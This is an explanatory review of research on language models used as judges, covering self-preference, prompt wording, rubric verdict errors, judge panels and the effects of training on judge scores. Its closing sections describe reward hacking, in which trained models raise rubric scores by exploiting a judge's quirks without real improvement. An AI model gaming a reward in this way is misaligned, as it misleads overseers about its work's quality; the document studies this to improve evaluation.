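Zheng and colleagues also compared how often each model's answers won when language models judged them and when people did. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often with GPT-4 as the judge than with people, and Claude v1's won about 25% more often with Claude as the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether models favour their own answers.

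Another early hint came from G-Eval, in which Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries written by people and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores even where human annotators preferred the human ones. However, the annotators barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so it is unclear which summaries were better. GPT-4 was also scoring a related model's summaries rather than its own.

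A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later studies needed a separate measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment from the score that a judge gives its own response. If the judge gives itself 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the bias is 1. This bias estimate is only as reliable as the gold judgment, which comes from other language models.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem by using mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be checked. They looked at pairs of answers, one from the judge and one from another model, in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its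 own answer was the wrong one in only a few of the pairs. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

Even the 86% may not reflect favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem might find any model's wrong answer convincing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. The table shows the average probability that the judge chose the inferior response on AlpacaEval, where a vote of three other models decided which response was inferior.

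| Judge | Its own response | Another model's response | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |

Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of the apparent self-preference to the judge's difficulty with the question. The rest varied by judge. Larger Qwen2.5 judges made fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but a larger share of those mistakes depended on which model had written the response.

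*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models select story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower.

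These gaps largely reflect quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in its own favour, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each judge's strictness and each selector's quality. Self-preference was 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, and 0.18 points when they included all ten judges, so the result depends partly on that exclusion.

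Chae and colleagues then told the judges, sometimes falsely, who had made each selection. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. It is safer to hide authorship from the judge, as with the notes about code.

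A judge may prefer text that resembles what it would write, and it can still see the style when the author is hidden. Awuni and colleagues studied this with judges and responses from four model families. They compared the support that different judges gave the same responses, because one judge's support for different responses also depends on their quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 16 points more support than it gave other responses, but Qwen's responses were also the best. Qwen responses got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge seemed unbiased when only its own verdicts were compared, but it also gave its own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. The average difference over the four families was 6.7 points, and allowing for human verdicts on quality did not reduce the effect.

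Familiarity may explain much of the preference judges show for responses from their own family. On average, a judge assigned each token about twice the probability in those responses as in others. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. This fits the earlier argument that metrics favour systems similar to their own model, but it doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, since some other feature could make a response both more predictable and more likely to be preferred. Awuni and colleagues recommend using judges from several families, so that no candidate is judged mainly by models from its own family.

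### Wording of the prompt

Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Claude v1 favoured the first answer partly because it was labelled "Assistant A". After Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the model favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs, down from 75%, and the second in 29%.

More recent judges' verdicts also depend on how the prompt is written. Claude Sonnet 4 called 24% of MT-Bench pairs a tie with Soumik's basic prompt, but only 4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. Adding a rubric with five criteria changed the five judges' agreement with the human labels by at most about 2 points on MT-Bench. On LLMBar, the same rubric lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5%. A prompt that works for one judge and dataset therefore needs testing again on another.

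A judge's verdicts may be unstable partly because it applies different standards to different pairs of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. On the hard pairs, this reduced the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers by 16%.

### Scores and choices that contradict each other

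A judge can score two summaries of the bridge story 3 and 4, then prefer the one it scored 3 when it sees them together. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted in 28.0% of pairs, including pairs where the scores tied but the judge then picked a winner. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scores and choices agreed 97% of the time when neither was a tie, but only 70% when ties were included.

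Pairwise choices can also contradict one another. Suppose a judge compares three summaries:

- It prefers A to B because A gives the reason for the closure.
- It prefers B to C because B is better written.
- It prefers C to A because C says how long the closure will last.

These choices form a cycle, so any scores for A, B and C must contradict at least one of them.

Most of the contradictions Wang and colleagues found involved ties, as when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. This can be rational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The remedy for position bias also creates such contradictions, since it turns conflicting verdicts into ties.

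TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities of each verdict in the two orders. In this made-up example, the judge's most likely verdict changes with the order:

| | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The usual remedy would record a tie, but TrustJudge chooses A because it has the highest sum. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method reduced the share of four-response sets that contained a contradiction from 11.7% to 2.8%. Agreement with human-checked labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Part of that rise may come from fewer ties, because a tie counts as wrong whenever one response is labeled the winner.

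For single scores, TrustJudge uses a 100-point scale and, much as G-Eval does, averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. This reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its choices from 28.0% to 22.6%. G-Eval's averaging on the five-point scale reduced it to 23.2%, so TrustJudge's additions made little further difference.

### Repeated runs

Running a judge again on the same input shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. Averaging the runs reduces this variation but not a constant error. If a judge's score is off by b on average and varies between runs with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

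$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Tiwari measured both bias and inconsistency in his September 2026 study of two judges that run on local computers. The judges scored each of 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model three times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

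Llama's scores were more consistent across runs but less accurate. Its scores for the same response had an average standard deviation of only 0.28 points, so averaging more runs would remove almost none of the 27.7-point error. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the human scores, so they were almost unrelated to quality.

Agreement between different judges can mislead in the same way. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with people's. The judges may share some errors, which comparing them with each other would not reveal.

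## Audits of individual rubric verdicts

A rubric score is the sum of many verdicts, so it can be right even when several of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose a program summarises the bridge story as "The harbour bridge will shut for half a year, and ferries will run for free." The story doesn't mention free ferries. Each criterion is worth one point.

| Criterion | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
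|---|---|---|
| Names the bridge | Met | Met |
| Gives the length of the closure | Met | Not met |
| Gives the reason for the closure | Not met | Not met |
| Makes only claims that the article supports | Not met | Met |

The judge doesn't recognise "half a year" as the length and overlooks the invented ferries. Both columns give 2 out of 4, so the score is right, but half the verdicts are wrong. A developer who relied on these verdicts would change the length, which was fine, and leave the false claim about ferries. Errors can also cancel across responses, as they did when Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers about solar cells.

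When errors don't cancel, they can change a score a lot. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task to set a new default file permission in Django, a framework for building websites. Four coding systems made the same effective change and no other, but three of their patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. A criterion can also be at fault, for example if it requires an implementation detail that the task left open. Comparing verdicts with human labels exposes misjudgements, but it doesn't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

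### Research reports and coding agents

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people label every verdict in RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items that each pair one output with one yes-or-no criterion. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, and these reports average 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's work, including commands, edits and failed attempts, and these records average 49,400 tokens.

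The criteria come from existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of them because nobody could check them reliably. One, for example, demanded the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date. Hired annotators and an internal team then separately labelled every item. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy over met and unmet criteria.

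| Judge | Research reports | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Median of all 18 judges | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges came close to the human figures. Those figures overstate human performance, though, because where the two teams agreed, their shared answer became the label, so both were counted as correct.

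Errors on individual criteria add up over a long rubric. If they were independent, a judge with 90% accuracy per verdict would get every verdict on a 12-criterion rubric right only 28% of the time. A judge with 79% accuracy would do so 6% of the time.

On research reports, judges did worse on criteria about logic and facts than on those about format and numbers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic. On coding, judges were weakest on criteria about tool use and following system and project rules, which require them to check the whole record, not just the final result.

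In one coding example, the agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the agent had kept the key secret, but the correct answer was "no".

Peng and colleagues read the frontier models' wrong verdicts and found that judges often accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was among the more lenient judges, so a judge's strictness on one task doesn't reliably predict its strictness on another.

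### Instruction following

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from existing ones to test whether judges can tell if a response followed an instruction. Its 3,486 items include conversations, instructions with several constraints, and rules set by a system prompt. People wrote or checked the criteria, but models assigned most of the labels.

Pan and colleagues first had four judges grade each response against its whole checklist, then discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The same judges then considered each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the item went into the Easy set. If not, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. Items on which those two agreed went into the Hard set, and the researchers discarded the rest.

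On a sample of 160 items, these labels matched human verdicts 85% of the time (kappa 0.70). A judge that always agreed with the human verdicts would therefore score about 85% on the benchmark.

Median balanced accuracy was 82% for the 10 judges tested on the Easy set and 71% for the 12 tested on the Hard set. On the Hard set, o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had also helped set the labels. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, GPT-4o 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. Both sets understate accuracy on ordinary rubrics, because even the Easy items had caused disagreement in the first round.

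Most of the four judges that Pan and colleagues examined in detail did worse than usual when judging format, role-playing, staying on topic, task completion and general quality. The differences were mostly a few points. GPT-4o was clearly weaker at judging the order of items in a response, with 61.3% accuracy compared with 71.2% overall. A program can check many such requirements about order and format more reliably than a judge.

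Criteria phrased as negatives can also confuse judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a HealthBench criterion that required the response to ask no follow-up questions, which two judges marked as met for a response consisting entirely of follow-up questions. Judges also have difficulty with partial credit. When Gemini 3 Flash graded chemistry answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of Autorubric, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across questions, and a partial-credit criterion lowered the kappa for the worst question.

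### Separate prompts, reasoning and repeated votes

Pan and colleagues tested whether judges do better with one criterion per prompt and with an explanation before the verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy on a sample of RubricEval.

| What the judge does | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, with explanations | 69.9% | 70.4% |
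| One criterion, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion, with an explanation | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate prompts and explanations each helped, and together they made scores less dependent on the judge. For the same responses, scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 ranged from 55% to 80% with the simplest method, and from 62% to 74% with both changes.

The results probably exaggerate the benefit of separate prompts, because the items were criteria on which judges had disagreed when they graded whole checklists. In RuVerBench, where items were not selected this way, putting several criteria in one prompt made little difference on research reports. But on coding, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per prompt, often by more than 10 points. The long record probably contributes to the loss, because the judge has to find evidence for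 each criterion in a different part of it.

Changing the prompt's strictness had less predictable effects. On coding, telling the judge to require explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi was the strongest of the six judges in this test, which doesn't fit Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, which left about 170 coding items, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

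A judge can also vote several times on the same criterion. On RuVerBench, this helped more with coding than with research reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that repeated verdicts on medical and science criteria agreed about 95% of the time. Tkachenko and colleagues found 97.2% agreement over eight runs of GPT-5 mini. Repeated verdicts can agree and still be wrong, but Tkachenko and colleagues also compared four judges with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts, and GPT-5 mini matched the experts best.

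### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a verdict without the response. Qwen2.5 7B graded four models' answers to HealthBench questions and two models' answers to ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions with their own rubrics. The researchers then trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion. It scored above 0.5 on standard classification measures, and sometimes above 0.8, even after adjustments for one verdict being more common than the other.

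This shows that the wording carries information about the verdict, but not that the judge ignored the response, because some criteria are easier to meet. Suppose 90% of summaries give the length of the bridge closure and 20% give the reason. Someone who always guesses "met" for the length and "not met" for the reason will match a perfect judge's verdicts 85% of the time without reading a summary. A more informative test would be to predict human verdicts from the same criteria and see whether the judge's verdicts are more predictable.

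Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the link, so they also ran two experiments in which the verdict should reverse. In one, Mistral 7B wrote two answers to the same question, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5 7B gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%. In the other experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama.

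These results are better evidence that this judge responds too little to its input, but some unchanged verdicts may be correct. If a criterion is "Advises the user to see a doctor today" and its reversal is "Advises the user not to see a doctor today", an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. Mistral may also have written some answers that didn't follow its instructions, although the researchers checked them. And Qwen2.5 7B is a small, old judge, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that lead RuVerBench.

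### Shared errors and panels of judges

A majority vote among judges can remove many errors if the judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would together be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but still only 80% if they always made the same mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether judges of very different design make different mistakes. It compares three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models are Jev, the commercial model that RubriX's designers also tested, and Perplexity's Decider. All five judged 5,003 criteria from seven benchmarks with human labels.

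On HealthBench, Jev gave 92 wrong verdicts when asked yes-or-no questions. The language models made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 27.5% expected by chance. The chance figure is based on how often each language model makes the same mistake on other responses with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for criteria that a judge often gets wrong.

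The overlap was greater when Jev was confident. On 12 of its most confident HealthBench errors, the language models made the same mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected by chance. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12, so disagreement among them can't explain the overlap.

On essays, dialogues and other responses with graded scales, the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with an expected 50.3%. The human labels are less certain here because raters disagreed on most of these items. Some labels also follow unwritten conventions. In a few Topical-Chat items, raters marked the chatbot's reply as using the fact even though it had no fact to use. Every language model usually marked such replies as not using it. These verdicts count as shared errors, although they fit the wording of the criterion better.

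A simple formula shows how shared errors limit a panel. If the errors of k judges correlate at ρ on average, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

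Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the verdicts of their three language models. The panel was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, but they identified that judge from the same data, and a developer may not know in advance which judge will be best. On HealthBench, the majority verdict was right about 77.4% of the time, behind Gemini (79.6%) but ahead of DeepSeek (76.4%) and Luna (70.4%). A panel can therefore reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge, even when it is less accurate than a good one. It can also do worse than its average member. On essays by learners of English, Luna and DeepSeek both strongly tended to score too low, and the panel was 12.8 points less accurate than Gemini.

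The strongest judges on RuVerBench shared fewer errors. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. A panel could therefore correct more of them, though the overlap is still higher than independent errors would produce at these accuracies. Frontier models may make more varied mistakes, or the two benchmarks may contain different kinds of difficult cases.

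Panels have clearer benefits when judges fail erratically. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Verga and colleagues that averaging the scores of several smaller, varied models could match or beat one large judge. Averaging reduces random errors, but one broken judge can still distort the result. If two judges score a response 4 and the third's output is unreadable and counts as 0, the average is 2.7, while the median is 4.

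Acharya and colleagues therefore replace the average with the geometric median, which extends the median to several qualities at once. It is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. They tested it on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, after corrupting 30% of the judges' scores. A panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total then had a lower error than Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion. These faults were artificial, and unreadable output occurred naturally in only 0.6% of cases on that dataset, although it reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts in another. The geometric median also can't correct the scores when most of the judges make the same mistake.

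A verdict is more likely to be right when a panel of judges agrees on it, but agreement doesn't prove it right. On 506 human-labelled criteria that Pan and colleagues chose because judges disagreed about them, a unanimous verdict from their four judges was right 96.6% of the time. When the four disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone reached 79.9%. Making judges agree more often doesn't necessarily improve their verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the clauses that judges disputed raised their agreement with one another but produced no detectable change in their agreement with people.

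### RAND's grader study and reliability tool

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared whole scores instead of single verdicts. The simplest method worked best overall. It gives the judge the task, the full rubric and the response in one prompt and asks for a score. The table shows the average distance from the expert score as a percentage of the scale (normalised mean absolute error).

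| Task | GPT-4.1 with the full rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 9.8% | 34.6% (Prometheus 1 13B) |
| Ordering DNA as an agent | 3.8% | 12.9% (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% (non-expert people) |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% (non-expert people) |

The widely quoted range of 9 to 25 percentage points is the reduction in error compared with the two weaker models, not the size of the error itself. The human comparison was a small pilot with three people per task. Adjusted for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays (statistically significant) and 1.5 points lower on biology (not significant).

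These results seem to conflict with RubricEval, where splitting up the rubric helped. One difference is who wrote the criteria. RAND's method for splitting rubrics used o4-mini to generate sub-criteria and tuned their weights on artificial examples. On harmful requests, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. For the biology answers, experts had already written the list of items to check. Checking them one at a time lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 12.0% to 14.4%. Using a separate prompt for each criterion therefore seems most useful when people wrote the criteria and the judge is weak. RAND's figures also measure only error in the total score, so mistakes on different parts of an answer can cancel out.

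*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's open-source tool for finding such weaknesses. The tool takes a judge, a rubric and some graded responses, then creates altered versions of the responses. Some alterations, such as rewriting a response so that it violates the rubric, should change the verdict. Others, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or changing the length, should not. The tool also repeats identical inputs, and it can edit the record of an agent's actions to add or remove a violation.

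The researchers tried it on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude model as judges. None of the judges was reliable on all four. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers tested layout changes that left the words unchanged, and on two of those three, these changes caused the lowest average accuracy. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of 16 edited records as violations, while the other three judges each recognised 14. Gemini accepted only 12 of the 16 records that complied with the rubric, while the others each accepted 15. The researchers had first tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark but replaced it because its written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

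Each test has 10 to 16 examples, so these results can reveal a serious fault but can't rank the judges. The altered examples also need checking, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records in which the tool was supposed to introduce a violation. The main reason was that the model making the edits often refused to write harmful content.

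## What happens when systems are revised or trained on judge scores

Most of the experiments so far use judges to measure responses, but developers also use judges to change what their systems produce. They keep the highest-scoring of several responses, have a model revise its answer after reading the judge's comments, or train the model to score higher. Errors that would cancel out in an average then matter more, because the highest-scoring response tends to be one that the judge overrates.

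Suppose a program writes 100 summaries of the bridge story. Their true quality averages 6 out of 10 and the judge's errors average zero, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 point. The average score will be close to 6, but the highest-scoring summary will typically score about 9.5, while its true quality will be about 7.8. With only 10 summaries, the figures are 8.2 and 7.1. Picking the top scorer still gives a better-than-average summary, but the score exaggerates the improvement, and the exaggeration grows with the number of candidates.

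Systematic errors do more damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score J for a response y into three parts:

$$J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here r is the true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random error. A constant bias doesn't change which response scores highest, but if the bias depends on something the system can change, such as length or self-praise, the system can raise its score without getting better. Training can have a larger effect than picking the highest-scoring response, because it can make a rare fault common if the judge overrates it.

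### Revising an answer on a judge's advice

Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own answers after reading a report from a Gemini judge, then checked the revised answers without a judge. They tested instruction following with IFEval, where a program can check constraints such as a required length or keyword. The other tasks were question answering (HaluEval) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The table shows the share of constraints met or answers that were correct after one revision.

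| Feedback | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True list of faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instruction following and arithmetic, the judge in the second row received only the response. For question answering, it also received the question, but not the source text containing the facts.

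On instruction following, the model fixed about as many constraints when it revised with this judge's reports as when it was simply asked to revise (90 versus 98), but it broke far more (331 versus 56). In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged a constraint that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

Further rounds lowered the share of constraints met. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. When the judge saw the instruction, the share rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points.

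A deployed judge usually sees the user's request, but it may not see rules in a separate system prompt. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request without any of its requirements on format, length and wording. The share of constraints met still fell by 8.0 points, 13.9 points worse than the result of simply asking for a revision.

The other two tasks show that revision can do harm by itself. On question answering, the reports from the judge without the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but the bare request lowered it by 3.0, so the reports may have had no effect of their own. On arithmetic, the bare request broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its answer by rereading an instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. Even when the judge saw the arithmetic problem, only about 20% of its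 complaints were right, and the model broke 29 solutions and fixed 23.

Claude Haiku 4.5's reports were more useful. When it was given the task or source, its reports raised the results by 7.1 points on instruction following, 15.7 on question answering and 5.7 on arithmetic. Without that material, they lowered all three. Both judges' reports did harm when the judge lacked the material, but the benefit of providing it depended on the judge.

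Helpful feedback differed from harmful feedback mainly in how often its complaints were correct. A developer can test whether a judge's feedback helps by comparing it with a bare request to revise, as Kumar and colleagues did. The Gemini judge's feedback raised instruction following from 84% to 88%, but the request alone raised it to 87%, so little of the gain can be credited to the judge's advice.

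### How verdicts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write responses like those with high rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward from a known answer or a set of tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to extend the method to medical and scientific questions that lack such a check.

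The model being trained, Qwen2.5 7B, writes 16 responses to each prompt. In one version of the method, GPT-4o mini decides which criteria each response meets, and the reward is the weighted share. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward R<sub>i</sub> with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

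Training makes a response more likely if its advantage A<sub>i</sub> is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose the model writes four summaries of the bridge story, and the rubric's criteria are the length of the closure (1.0), the reason for it (0.7) and the ferry (0.3).

| Summary | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| B | Length and reason | 0.85 | +0.67 |
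| C | Length | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| D | Reason | 0.35 | −1.25 |

If C says the bridge will close "for safety" and the judge wrongly accepts this as the reason, C's reward rises to 0.85 and its advantage to +0.36, so training now encourages the vague phrase.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this version with simpler rewards by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

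| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference was as useful as a reference answer, and adding a reference improved the rubric further. But GPT-4o mini produced both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. Rubric rewards also beat the judge's plain score by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That gain is smaller, but it hardly depends on a judge because the questions have known answers.

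Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, replaced the fixed rubric with one written for each comparison. The model writes a group of responses, and the software randomly chooses one of them as an anchor. For every other response, the judge lists how it differs from the anchor and writes weighted criteria about those differences. A general written guide, the meta-rubric, tells the judge how to choose them. The judge then scores the response against the anchor on each criterion, from −2 (worse) to +2 (better), and software computes the reward:

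$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k} + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c$$

Here v<sub>k</sub> is the verdict on criterion k and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. Each φ<sub>c</sub> is +1 if the response passes a check that a program can make, such as a word limit, and −1 if it fails. The constant γ sets how much these checks count. If a summary is much better than the anchor at giving the reason (weight 3) but slightly less well written (weight 1), the first term is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25.

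With Qwen3-235B as the judge, a model trained on this reward averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks. The same model averaged 68.4 when trained with a conventional reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to give each response a single score. Scoring each response by itself under the same principles gave 69.4, so comparing responses seems to help. Almost three quarters of the gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. Jia and colleagues trained only one model this way, so the average is modest evidence of a general improvement.

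### What models learn from a flawed rubric

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that a model's score on its training rubric is bound to rise whether the model improves or only learns the judge's quirks, so researchers need a separate measure of improvement.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and the researchers calculated the share that all three rejected.

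With GPT-4o mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as giving the length of a closure but not the reason for it. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point.

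Even with a better judge, training produced responses that the panel liked less overall. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the same panel compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

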